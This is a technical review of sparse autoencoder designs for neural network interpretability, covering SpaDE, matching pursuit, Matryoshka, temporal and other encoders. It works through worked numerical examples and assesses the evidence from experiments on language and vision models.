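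Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for the right L0 without knowing the true concepts by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms. In the toy data, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one at which probes using only a few latents worked best. They concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

This check may be less reliable when concepts are related or curved. The latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz have similar directions, and when many latents tile a circle, neighbouring latents have almost parallel directions. A curved concept also has no single correct L0, because an SAE could represent each point on a circle with one active latent by tiling the circle, or with two by reconstructing it exactly.

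### Measuring dimension in a real network

To find out how much harm a fixed budget does in practice, one would have to measure how many dimensions each of many concepts occupies in the same network. Gupta and colleagues show how to isolate one concept. They took excerpts of ordinary web text that end in a weekday, made seven versions of each that differ only in the day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removes whatever the surrounding text contributes equally to all seven.

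Researchers could do the same for a large sample of concepts and count the directions that account for, say, 90% of the remaining variance. They would need many values of each concept, because seven values can differ in at most six directions. They could then change the activation in those directions while setting the rest to its average, as Engels and colleagues did for weekdays, and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

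The next step would be to train TopK, BatchTopK and ReLU SAEs with the same average L0, using closely spaced values of k, and compare each concept's normalised error with its dimension. If the error rises with dimension much faster for TopK than for the others, the fixed budget is an obstacle. If nearly all concepts have between one and four dimensions, the fixed budget probably matters little. The comparison should also account for each concept's variance, because BatchTopK can miss a low-variance concept whatever its dimension.

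## Whether SpaDE, an encoder designed for both properties, finds more concepts

ReLU and JumpReLU latents can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the rest, and TopK activates the same number of latents for every input. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to avoid both limits. Wherever they scored individual latents, SpaDE did at least as well as ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, and usually better. But the concepts in those experiments formed clusters, which suit a distance-based encoder, and no independent group appears to have tested SpaDE on a large language model.

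### From distances to a code

Each SpaDE latent has a prototype, a point in activation space that training can move. The encoder turns an activation x into a code in three steps:

1. It measures the squared distance dᵢ = ‖x − wᵢ‖² from x to each prototype wᵢ.
2. It multiplies every squared distance by −λ, where λ is a positive number that training also adjusts. The nearest prototype then has the largest value.
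3. It moves this list of values to the nearest point on the probability simplex, which is the set of codes whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1.

Martins and Astudillo introduced the third step in 2016 under the name sparsemax. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), which uses sparsemax in a different SAE, gives a simple way to calculate it, which is to subtract the same number τ from every entry and replace negative results with zero. The value of τ is chosen so that the remaining entries add up to 1.

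The earlier comparison of ReLU and TopK used the vector v = (0.9, 0.4, −0.2). If only the first two entries stay positive, then 0.9 + 0.4 − 2τ = 1, so τ = 0.15. Subtracting τ from the third entry gives −0.35, which becomes zero, so the code is (0.75, 0.25, 0). ReLU would return (0.9, 0.4, 0).

SpaDE's own values are never positive, because they are squared distances multiplied by −λ. This doesn't matter, since adding the same number to every entry changes τ by that number and leaves the code as it was. Subtracting 1 from each entry of v gives (−0.1, −0.6, −1.2), which are the values for squared distances of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.2 with λ = 1. For the same three distances, a larger λ gives a sparser code:

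| λ | Values after scaling | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (−0.05, −0.3, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) |
| 1 | (−0.1, −0.6, −1.2) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.2, −1.2, −2.4) | (1, 0, 0) |

A latent is active if its prototype isn't much farther from x than the nearer prototypes are. Specifically, the amounts by which its prototype's squared distance from x exceeds that of each nearer prototype must add up to less than 1/λ. With λ = 1, the second latent has a total of 0.5 and is active, while the third has a total of 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7 and is not.

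The number of active latents therefore depends on the input, even when λ is fixed. An activation close to one prototype and far from the others has one active latent, whereas an activation surrounded by many prototypes at similar distances can have many.

This lets SpaDE represent concepts with different numbers of dimensions. Because the activities add up to 1, the reconstruction is a weighted average of atoms. Averages of two atoms form a line segment and averages of three form a triangle, so filling a region of d dimensions takes at least d + 1 atoms. SpaDE's atoms can have any length, because the activities can't grow to compensate for short atoms.

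### One region around each prototype

SpaDE can isolate the middle one of three clusters on a line, which no half-space can do. Suppose the clusters are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin, each has a prototype at its centre, and λ = 2. The middle latent is then active only between 1.25 and 2.75:

| Distance x | Active latents | Activity of the middle latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 1.75 | 1 and 2 | 2x − 2.5 |
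| 1.75 to 2.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.25 to 2.75 | 2 and 3 | 5.5 − 2x |

Hindupur and colleagues describe such receptive fields as local, but they are local only relative to other prototypes. The activities must add up to 1, so at least one latent is active for every possible input. In the example, the latent for the cluster at 3 has an activity of 1 at both 3 and 300.

The table also shows how SpaDE is related to a ReLU encoder. A ReLU latent always has the same weight, so its activity can only rise in one direction. The middle SpaDE latent has a weight of 2 in the first row, 0 in the second and −2 in the third. In general, if m latents are active and w̄ is the average of their prototypes, then for every latent i

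zᵢ = ReLU(2λ(wᵢ − w̄)·x + bᵢ),

where bᵢ is 1/m minus λ times the difference between ‖wᵢ‖² and the average of ‖wⱼ‖² over the active latents. The weights and biases change only when the set of active latents changes. Hindupur and colleagues stress that this equivalence is exact, not an approximation.

SpaDE's encoder is piecewise linear, even though it uses squared distances. The squared distance equals ‖x‖² − 2wᵢ·x + ‖wᵢ‖², and ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so it doesn't affect sparsemax's output. The remaining terms are a weighted sum and a bias, as in other SAEs.

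With prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 0.5, these remaining values at distance t are t − 0.5, 2t − 2 and 3t − 4.5. Adding 0.5 to each gives t, 2t − 1.5 and 3t − 4, the same values as in the earlier example of a TopK encoder with a separate bias for each latent. With k = 1 and suitable biases, TopK would therefore also select the nearest prototype. The TopK encoder in the experiments had no separate biases, so part of SpaDE's advantage over it may come from the biases implicit in using distances rather than from sparsemax.

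SpaDE's receptive fields are also limited in shape, because each one is always convex as a whole. Hindupur and colleagues describe each field as a union of convex polytopes, which are flat-sided regions without dents, and write in their blog post that these polytopes can "warp and bend" to match the data. The union is convex because of the rule for when a latent is active. Each amount in the rule's total is either zero or a linear function of x. At any point between two activations, the total is at most the larger of its values at those two activations. A latent that is active at both is therefore active everywhere between them.

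So a single SpaDE latent can isolate a concept only if the smallest convex region around the concept's activations contains no other data. Zhang and colleagues gave the same condition for a group of ReLU latents that must all be active. SpaDE can do with one latent what would otherwise take a group, which makes it easier to look up concepts one at a time. But a single SpaDE latent can't isolate any concept that such a group couldn't. It still can't isolate a concept whose activations form a ring around another concept, or the faint concept whose three activations surround the origin.

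### Training pulls prototypes towards the data

An L1 penalty would have no effect on SpaDE, because the activities always add up to 1. Hindupur and colleagues instead use a penalty from a dictionary learning method called K-Deep Simplex:

R(z) = Σ zᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖².

This penalty is the average squared distance from x to the prototypes, weighted by their activities. For squared distances of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.2, the code (0.75, 0.25, 0) has a penalty of 0.225, while (1, 0, 0) has a penalty of 0.1. Training can reduce the penalty by moving active prototypes closer to the data or by shifting activity to nearer prototypes, which makes codes sparser.

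If λ is so large that only the nearest latent is active, the penalty is the squared distance to the nearest prototype. Minimising the sum of these distances over the data is k-means, a standard way of dividing data into clusters. Hindupur and colleagues accept that the penalty gives SpaDE a soft bias towards clustering.

The encoder thus also assumes that distance separates concepts. Suppose concept A's activations range from 0 to 8 along a line, and concept B's are all at 10. A flat boundary at 9 separates the two. If SpaDE has one prototype in the middle of each concept, at 4 and 10, the boundary between them is at 7 even when λ is very large, so B's latent is also active for some of A's activations.

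Moving A's prototype to 8 would put the boundary at 9, but the penalty pulls that prototype back towards the middle of A. Extra prototypes for A would also help, though they would split A among several latents. Hindupur and colleagues warn that a latent may still respond to several concepts if Euclidean distance doesn't separate those concepts.

### Synthetic clusters and an artificial grammar

On the six clusters in a plane, SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 for both the near and the far clusters, although its codes split one cluster into two groups. On the five clusters of different dimension, it used more latents for clusters of higher dimension, and at one setting the number of active latents matched the dimension almost perfectly. Its latents stayed specific to one cluster at both sparsity levels that Hindupur and colleagues examined, whereas some ReLU and JumpReLU latents were active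 for several clusters when codes were less sparse. These results confirm that the design works as intended, but round clusters are close to the ideal case for an encoder that measures distances to points.

Hindupur and colleagues next tested SAEs on a real network. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar, a set of random rules that produces English-like strings in subject-verb-object order. They then trained SAEs with 256 latents on the transformer's 128-entry activations between the two layers. The concepts were the parts of speech.

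In a three-dimensional plot of the activations, the parts of speech formed clusters, and SpaDE's prototypes spread across them. The clusters differed in dimension, measured as the number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance. As predicted, TopK needed a different k for each part of speech to bring its normalised error below 5%.

SpaDE's best latents had an F1 score of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower scores, which peaked at a different sparsity level for each part of speech.

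All four SAEs gave different codes to different parts of speech, so they all captured the distinction. But ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each had individual latents that were active for several parts of speech, while SpaDE didn't. If a group of latents can count as finding a concept, the gap between the SAEs would probably be smaller.

SpaDE also distinguished words by their position in the sentence more sharply than the other SAEs did. Hindupur and colleagues present this as a strength, and it would be one if the network uses position. But someone looking for a single "noun" latent might find several, for nouns in different positions. This is a form of feature splitting, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised when its codes are very sparse.

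### Ten classes of photographs

Hindupur and colleagues ran a test on a large existing network, the vision model DINOv2. They took about 1,500 photographs from each of ten classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. DINOv2 produces 261 activations for each photograph, most of them for small patches. Each SAE had only 200 latents and was trained with 50 passes through all of these activations, about 200 million in total.

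SpaDE had the highest F1 scores for all ten classes. For four of them (tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump), its best latent had an F1 of 1. The scores of ReLU and JumpReLU varied from class to class.

As in the grammar test, the complete codes of all four SAEs separated the classes well. Many latents in the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs were active for several classes, while SpaDE had such overlap only in certain pairs of latents. So SpaDE latents can share classes too, as you would expect when distance doesn't separate the classes perfectly.

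The meaning of the perfect scores depends on how the patches are labelled. If each patch takes the class of its photograph, a latent with an F1 of 1 for tench must be active on every patch of every tench photograph, including patches of water and of the hands holding the fish. A latent that picked out fins perfectly would have much lower recall for tench.

Hindupur and colleagues found SpaDE latents for fins, hands, faces, church windows and dogs' snouts, and others that separated foreground from background. These seem closer to the concepts people hope to find than a latent for everything in a tench photograph. But the evidence for them is maps showing which parts of selected images activate a latent. Without similar maps or scores for the other three SAEs, we can't tell whether SpaDE found more of these concepts than they did.

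### Why SpaDE scored higher

Careful tuning is unlikely to explain SpaDE's higher scores, at least in the grammar test. Hindupur and colleagues trained the other three SAEs at a range of sparsity levels and reported the best F1 score for each concept. For SpaDE, they kept the penalty strength that had worked best on the synthetic clusters. This favored the other SAEs, which would probably do worse in normal use, where nobody has labels to choose the best setting.

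The DINOv2 test lacked the same safeguard because the researchers chose the training settings by reconstruction error, and the settings that give the best reconstruction may not give the best F1. They also report two learning rates for JumpReLU in that test, 0.001 in the main text and 0.0001 in the appendix, which makes JumpReLU's result harder to interpret.

A more serious problem is that the labels were mutually exclusive. Every word had one part of speech and every photograph had one class, so it made sense to assign each activation to its nearest prototype. If the parts of speech form clusters, k-means would probably separate many of them too. The researchers compared only the four SAEs, and including k-means would have shown how much SpaDE adds to ordinary clustering.

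The dictionaries were also small. They had 200 latents for DINOv2 activations with 768 entries, whereas SAEs usually have at least as many latents as entries. With so few latents, the other SAEs may have had to use the same latent for several classes to reconstruct the data. A larger dictionary might have let their latents specialise, but it might also have split SpaDE's classes into narrower groups and reduced its F1.

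The cutoff for counting a latent as active could also matter. If the cutoff is close to zero, as it was in the synthetic tests, a ReLU latent that is strongly active for one class and faintly active for the others gets a low F1. A higher cutoff moves the latent's flat boundary and could raise its F1 without further training.

For the same reason, the lower scores don't show that the concepts lacked flat boundaries. Hindupur and colleagues took the variation in ReLU and JumpReLU scores as a sign that some parts of speech and image classes are easier to separate linearly than others. But Zhang and colleagues' results for tench showed that a single ReLU latent can score badly even on a class that a flat boundary separates easily. SpaDE may do better on such concepts because its penalty encourages latents to specialise.

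Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of designing an encoder around known properties of the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose, and they say that properties other than the two they considered may turn out to be crucial. Their experiments support that modest claim fairly well, but offer much less support for the idea that SpaDE would find more concepts in the activations of a large language model, where several concepts are usually present at once.

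### Activations that contain many concepts

A code that adds up to 1 is poorly suited to concepts that occur together, because it makes the reconstruction a weighted average, while the linear representation hypothesis describes an activation as a sum. Suppose two perpendicular concepts, each with strength 1, sometimes appear alone and sometimes together. If each atom correctly reconstructs its concept when it appears alone, equal activities of 0.5 reconstruct the pair at only half strength. The squared error is then 0.5, a quarter of the activation's squared length. A third latent for the pair would fix this, but 20 concepts have more than a million possible combinations.

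Hindupur and colleagues show that the constraint doesn't have to have this effect if the atoms are longer and an added atom of length zero takes up the remaining activity. In the example, atoms of length 2 would give the first concept alone the code (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the pair the code (0.5, 0.5, 0), and both reconstructions would be exact. After rescaling, codes of this type can describe any data that ordinary sparse coding can. The proof shows that suitable codes exist, but it doesn't show that SpaDE's encoder can compute them or that training would find them.

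Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested SpaDE on activations that contain many concepts at once. The activations came from OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and each one carries information about all 64 squares of the board. The researchers compared eight types of SAE with 8,192 latents, including SpaDE and a variant that measures angles to the prototypes instead of distances. For a fair comparison, they chose SAEs with a similar L0, between 184 and 260.

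The main task was to detect illegal moves by how far the code shifted from one move to the next. Cao and colleagues scored this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The raw activations reached 0.68. Among the SAEs, a gated SAE did best, at about 0.75, ahead of SpaDE. A gated SAE's encoder computes whether a latent is active separately from how active it is.

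Detecting illegal moves differs from finding a latent for each concept, so this result is little evidence of whether SpaDE achieves its main purpose. A more relevant measure in the same work is the average F1 score of the latents that best match each possible fact of the form "this square is empty" or "this square holds my disc". Cao and colleagues allowed the cutoff for an active latent to vary, which avoids the problem of faint activity. The highest possible average was 0.667 because of how the measure treats empty squares, and none of the eight types of SAE scored much above 0.5. So neither SpaDE nor its variant gave every fact about the board its own latent.

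The comparison has some weaknesses. Cao and colleagues trained SpaDE, its variant and one other SAE on rescaled activations, but for the other five types they used existing SAEs trained on the original activations. The comparison also isn't independent, since Hindupur and Ba also worked on the original SpaDE paper.

No published test seems to show how well SpaDE isolates concepts in a large language model. Bhalla and colleagues compared five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B, but SpaDE was not one of them.

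Nobody seems to have tested directly whether SpaDE has trouble representing sums of many concepts with averages of atoms. One test would be to repeat the synthetic cluster experiments with two, five and then twenty concepts in each input, and check whether SpaDE's error rises faster than that of the other SAEs.

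## How other encoders and decoders change what is found

SpaDE's encoder uses distances instead of weighted sums, but it still computes every latent at once from a single activation, and its decoder still adds up atoms. Other designs pick latents in sequence, train dictionaries of several sizes together, take neighbouring tokens into account, or change which codes can be passed to the decoder. Each design relies on a different assumption about how a network arranges its concepts. Most of them improve some score, but it is harder to find examples of concepts in large networks that they found and a standard SAE missed.

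### Picking atoms one at a time

Matching pursuit is an older algorithm for sparse coding. At each step it finds the atom whose inner product with the residual, the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, is largest. It gives that atom an activity equal to the inner product, subtracts the atom's contribution and repeats. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure as the encoder of an SAE called MP-SAE.

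The extra steps can handle the earlier example of the faint concept, which no ReLU latent could. Suppose concept 1 appears with strength 0.2 alongside concept 2, so the activation is 0.2w₁ + w₂, or (−0.3, 0.87).

1. The inner products with the three atoms are −0.3, 0.9 and −0.6. Matching pursuit picks atom 2 with an activity of 0.9, which leaves a residual of (0.15, 0.09).
2. The inner products with the residual are 0.15, 0 and −0.15. Matching pursuit picks atom 1 with an activity of 0.15.

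The code is now (0.15, 0.9, 0), and two more steps bring it to (0.19, 0.98, 0), close to the true strengths. In the original activation, concept 2 pushed the inner product for concept 1 below zero. Subtracting concept 2 removed most of that interference. When concept 2 appears alone, the first step leaves no residual, so latent 1 stays inactive. Latent 1 is therefore active exactly when concept 1 is present.

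The onion networks that Csordás and colleagues studied read their memory much as matching pursuit does, removing the largest token before reading the next. If the directions a and b are perpendicular, matching pursuit would split a + 0.1b into a with activity 1 and b with activity 0.1. The code would then contain the whole sequence, but only the size of each activity would show a token's position, and no latent would represent "b in second position".

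MP-SAE assumes that a broad concept and its narrower versions have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level of a hierarchy may overlap. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just picked, so the next pick tends to add something new.

Costa and colleagues tested this on 20 synthetic concepts. Eleven were broad, and three of those had three narrower versions each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. MP-SAE recovered every concept when concepts at the same level had a cosine similarity of 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the similarities only partly, and at 0.9 it separated the two levels but lost the similarities within them.

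MP-SAE differed from the other SAEs in more than its encoder. Costa and colleagues trained the others to use 1.36 active latents on average, which was the true average number of concepts per input. MP-SAE kept adding atoms until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing, so its training did not reward using fewer latents. Dorrell traced absorption to that reward, so its absence may explain part of the result. The test also involved no superposition, because there were 20 dimensions for the 20 concepts.

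On four vision models, MP-SAE reconstructed activations better than the other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Running it for more steps after training can activate more latents and never increases the error, whereas TopK's error can rise if k differs from its training value. The only language model in the study was a four-layer network with about a million parameters, trained on children's stories. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports that MP-SAE reconstructs better and learns hierarchical latents, but its tests used images of handwritten digits.

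Costa and colleagues compared standard SAEs with MP-SAEs on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. They scored each latent by dividing its average activity on images by the sum of its average activities on images and on captions, so a score near 1 means that the latent responds almost only to images, and a score near 0 almost only to captions. Most latents in the standard SAEs scored near 0 or 1, while many MP-SAE latents fell in between. Costa and colleagues suggest that the MP-SAE's early steps remove what is specific to images or to text, leaving what the two have in common.

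A latent with a middling score doesn't necessarily represent one concept, because a latent that was active for pictures of dogs and for captions about cars would also score 0.5. One would have to check whether the same latents are active for an image and its own caption.

The extra steps also take more computation. A simple implementation with 100 active latents compares the residual with the whole dictionary 100 times, while a standard encoder makes one such pass over the activation. Picking the best atom at each step can also lead to mistakes. Suppose three concepts have the directions a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). If a and b are present with strength 1 and c is absent, the activation is (1, 1, 0). Its inner products with a, b and c are 1, 1 and 1.2, so matching pursuit wrongly picks c first.

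### Nested dictionaries that keep broad concepts

Matryoshka SAEs keep the encoder and change the training objective. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) puts the latents in a fixed order and trains the first m of them to reconstruct the activation without the rest, for several values of m. The largest SAEs in the paper used m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and the loss is the sum of the five squared errors. This objective assumes that concepts form levels from broad to narrow, and that the broad ones alone give a useful approximation.

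The labrador example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", and the activation for a labrador is w_dog + w_lab. The smallest dictionary's squared error is 1 if the dog latent is active and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the squared error for every labrador, while reducing the L1 penalty by only 0.59λ, or 0.06 with λ = 0.1.

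This protection applies only between latents in different blocks. If the "dog" and "labrador" latents are both in the block between the 2,048th and 6,144th latents, they take part in the same reconstructions, and training favors absorption as much as it would in an ordinary SAE.

Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with an average of 40 active per token. To measure absorption, they looked for tokens where a probe could identify the first letter, but the latents for that letter did not activate and a more specific latent activated in their place.

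| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption with only a small loss in reconstruction, although training took about 50% longer. They also did better when the researchers switched off the latents for one class and checked whether a classifier for that class failed while classifiers for other classes kept working. Their latents were about as easy for a language model to describe as those of BatchTopK SAEs.

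For a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" because a separate Lily latent activated instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the broad latent intact and also had latents for Lily, Sue and female names in general.

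However, nesting can distort the atoms. On the synthetic concepts that Costa and colleagues used, Matryoshka SAEs avoided absorption in some runs, but the atoms of narrow concepts with the same parent pointed partly away from each other. Dorrell's work suggests an explanation. A dictionary with no latents for dog breeds does best if its dog atom points slightly towards all of the breeds. A labrador latent in a larger dictionary then has to add "labrador" and cancel the traces of the other breeds, so its atom points partly away from them.

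*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states that the nested objective doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear at different sparsity levels or in different training runs.

### Using the order of words

Standard SAEs ignore the order of the tokens in a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by interpreting the sparsity penalty as a prior, an assumption about which codes are likely before seeing the data. Because the loss adds up a separate term for each token, the tokens are independent under this prior, and the expected sparsity is the same at every position.

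Lubana and colleagues found, however, that the intrinsic dimension of language model activations grew steadily with position in the text, as if each token added new information. A weighted sum of the activations for the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

A standard latent can still stay active over many tokens despite this mismatch, since a prior only penalizes some codes more than others. But training doesn't reward continuity. If two codes for a token are equally sparse and accurate, they get the same loss, even if one is more similar to the previous token's code.

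Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts,

xₜ = Dpₜ + Dnₜ,

with the same dictionary D for both. An attention layer computes the predictable code pₜ by mixing encoded versions of the earlier tokens, using the current token to decide how much weight each one gets. A TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the novel code nₜ from what remains. In a story about Harry Potter, the predictable part might carry the fact that the text is about Harry, while the novel part carries the latest word. The method assumes independence between tokens only for the novel part.

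After training on a billion tokens from Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as BatchTopK. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length. Used alone, however, it explained only 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 66%. So most of what distinguishes one token from another was still in the sparse code.

The predictable code captured slowly changing information that the standard codes captured poorly. Lubana and colleagues divided the activations for a text into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half. On a measure of similarity where 1 is a perfect match, the predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half, while the three standard SAEs scored 0.35–0.37. In 50 synthetic stories, predictable codes were similar for tokens from the same event but not for tokens from different events. The standard codes mostly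 grouped tokens by word, placing instances of "and" together, for example.

The predictable code isn't sparse, so it can't serve as a list of concepts. Training could also fail because the two parts compete to reconstruct the same activation. This happened often with Llama until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK for the novel part. In a late layer of Llama, the novel part eventually took over much of the reconstruction, which they interpret as the model discarding context it no longer needs.

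In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) kept an ordinary sparse code but changed the loss. They assume that the meaning of a text changes slowly from token to token, while grammar changes quickly. The first 20% of the latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as in a Matryoshka SAE. An extra loss term encourages these latents to take similar values on neighbouring tokens.

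Similarity alone would reward latents that never change, so the loss also compares different texts. If s₁ is the cosine similarity between the codes for a token and the token before it, and s₂, s₃, … are its similarities to tokens from other texts in the batch, the loss for that token is

−log(e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)).

With two texts and similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.37. If all codes were identical, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would rise to 0.69.

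On exam questions, probes identified a question's subject, and which question a token came from, more accurately with these SAEs than with Matryoshka or BatchTopK SAEs, with little or no loss of accuracy on parts of speech. But the result depended on which tokens the training loss compared. When it compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy on Pythia-160M rose by 0.11 for identifying the question and fell by 0.10 for parts of speech. The choice of loss therefore changed which concepts were easy to find, and no setting was best for all of them.

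In the main practical test, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues used a dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two replies, and compared each latent's average activity on chosen and rejected replies. The temporal SAE highlighted latents for crime and violence, as one would hope, while a Matryoshka SAE highlighted latents for bicycle parts and ecosystems. The temporal SAE also highlighted latents for formal language and quotations, which led the researchers to notice that rejected replies tended to be longer. This was useful to learn, although they could also have found it by counting words.

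### What a linear decoder with non-negative codes rules out

All of these designs reconstruct an activation as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of atoms, so a latent adds the same direction whatever else is present. Suppose a network represents a concept along (1, 0) when it appears alone but along (0, 1) when a second concept is present. A linear decoder needs a separate latent to reconstruct each case, even if the network treats both as one concept.

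If the codes can't be negative, a latent can add its atom but not subtract it. With a fixed set of active latents, the reconstructions fill a cone, a flat-sided region that widens from the constant vector. To cover a curve that surrounds that vector, an SAE has to use different sets of active latents for different parts of the curve.

AbsTopK, which Zhu and colleagues proposed, removes the second restriction by keeping the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. For v = (0.9, 0.4, −0.6) and k = 2, TopK returns (0.9, 0.4, 0) and AbsTopK returns (0.9, 0, −0.6). With signed entries, two perpendicular atoms are enough to represent a circle, instead of the three or more that non-negative codes need, and a one-step encoder can compute their activities exactly. One latent can also represent a concept with two opposite sides, which would otherwise need a pair of opposite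 atoms.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) adopted AbsTopK for this reason in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, arguing that such pairs in practice halve what a dictionary can represent. Their SAEs had lower reconstruction error than standard TopK SAEs and gave more consistent results. They also changed other parts of the design, so negative codes may account for only some of the improvement.

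When concepts are only ever present or absent, allowing negative codes can also cause errors that non-negative codes avoid. If concepts 1 and 2 in the plane of three arrows are each present with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), and its inner products with the arrows are 1, 1 and −2. AbsTopK with k = 1 returns (0, 0, −2). This reconstructs the activation exactly with a single latent, but it gives concept 3 a negative value and misses the two concepts that are present. AbsTopK suits a network whose concepts can take both positive and negative values.

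Bilinear autoencoders, which Dooms and Gauderis proposed in 2025, use products of two weighted sums of the activation, so they can describe curved boundaries. For example, adding x₁ × x₁ to x₂ × x₂ gives the squared distance from the origin in a plane. A latent that is active when this number exceeds a threshold can isolate a concept whose activations form a ring around another concept, which no single ReLU or SpaDE latent can do. But the squared distance is the same all the way round the ring, so other latents would have to encode where on the ring an activation lies.

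This flexibility makes latents harder to interpret, because the effect of moving an activation in a given direction depends on where the activation starts. A single direction therefore no longer describes what a latent responds to. A general quadratic function of 4,096 entries also has about 8.4 million coefficients, whereas a product of two weighted sums needs only 8,192.

### Atoms made from real activations

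Archetypal SAEs restrict the directions a dictionary can contain. As Nelson and colleagues describe them, Fel and colleagues required every atom to lie in the convex hull of the data, so each atom is a weighted average of real activations. Fel and colleagues found that this made dictionaries from different training runs more alike.

The constraint assumes that each concept's direction resembles activations the network actually produces. This is plausible for a concept that sometimes appears almost alone, but much less plausible for one that always appears with another.

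Suppose the activation is (0, 0) when there is no dog, (1, 0) for an ordinary dog and (1, 1) for a labrador. The permitted atoms are weighted averages of these points, which fill a triangle. Every point in the triangle contains at least as much "dog" as "labrador", so no atom can point in the labrador direction, (0, 1). But (1, 0) and (1, 1) are both permitted, and they form the dictionary that absorption produces. The restriction can therefore make dictionaries more consistent without making them more faithful to the network. Subtracting the average activation first would make the labrador direction available, because the triangle would then surround the origin and contain a short vector in every direction.

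### Groups of atoms as the unit

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues conclude that future methods should treat shapes, rather than single directions, as the basic units. One way is to build the dictionary from small groups of atoms that each switch on or off as a whole. *Structuring Sparsity* used dictionaries of this type on vision models. Lamsiyah and colleagues' list of current designs includes subspace methods, gates that link parent and child latents, and dictionaries built by combining smaller ones. They argue that how useful such a design is depends on whether its directions or groups capture the distinction a researcher wants to study.

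Grouping latents could remove the L1 penalty's pressure to scatter a curved concept over many narrow latents. Suppose a group represents a circle of radius 1 with two perpendicular atoms and allows negative codes, and its penalty is the length of its part of the code, √(z₁² + z₂²). This penalty is 1 everywhere on the circle. Narrow latents can't reconstruct the circle exactly with a smaller penalty, because their activities must add up to at least 1 for any point on it.

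But the same penalty can put unrelated concepts in one group. If two perpendicular concepts both have strength 1, the total penalty is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with one group containing both. Concepts that often appear together might therefore end up in one group even if the network uses them independently. Someone also has to choose the group sizes in advance or find a way to learn them. Within a group, rotating a pair of atoms gives another pair that works equally well, so the individual atoms have no meaning of their own.

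### Whether a new design has found a missing concept

The strongest example comes from Temporal Feature Analysis. Lubana and colleagues drew a graph of nine points connected by lines and labelled each point with an everyday word, such as "apple" or "car". They then took a random walk of 500 steps along the lines and gave Gemma-2-2B the resulting string of words. The model gradually learned to predict words that were neighbours in the graph. It can't have learned the graph in training, because the researchers had assigned the words arbitrarily.

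When Lubana and colleagues plotted the predictable code in two dimensions, the plot reproduced the graph's layout. Plots of the novel code and the codes of standard SAEs reproduced it only in part. They then replaced the model's position in the plot with that of a different word. With the predictable code, the model's next predictions changed as the graph implied for four of the nine words. None of the other codes allowed this kind of edit.

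This is stronger evidence than a better score, because it includes a test of whether the model uses the structure found in the code. But the edit failed for five words, and the structure appeared across a dense code as a whole rather than in a single latent that someone could have found and labelled. The graph was also visible in a two-dimensional plot of the original activations, so finding it didn't require an autoencoder. The predictable code also draws on earlier tokens, which a standard SAE does not take as input.

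The first-letter results for Matryoshka SAEs are a fairer comparison, because the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs had the same size and the same average number of active latents. BatchTopK had no single latent for many of the first letters that Matryoshka found, but it did have groups of about three latents for each letter. Whether it missed those letters depends on whether a group of latents counts as finding a concept. The researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

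In the clearest null result, none of the SAE designs that Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B, including Matryoshka SAEs, captured curved concepts compactly. The Matryoshka objective protects broad categories, but evidently not circles and curves.

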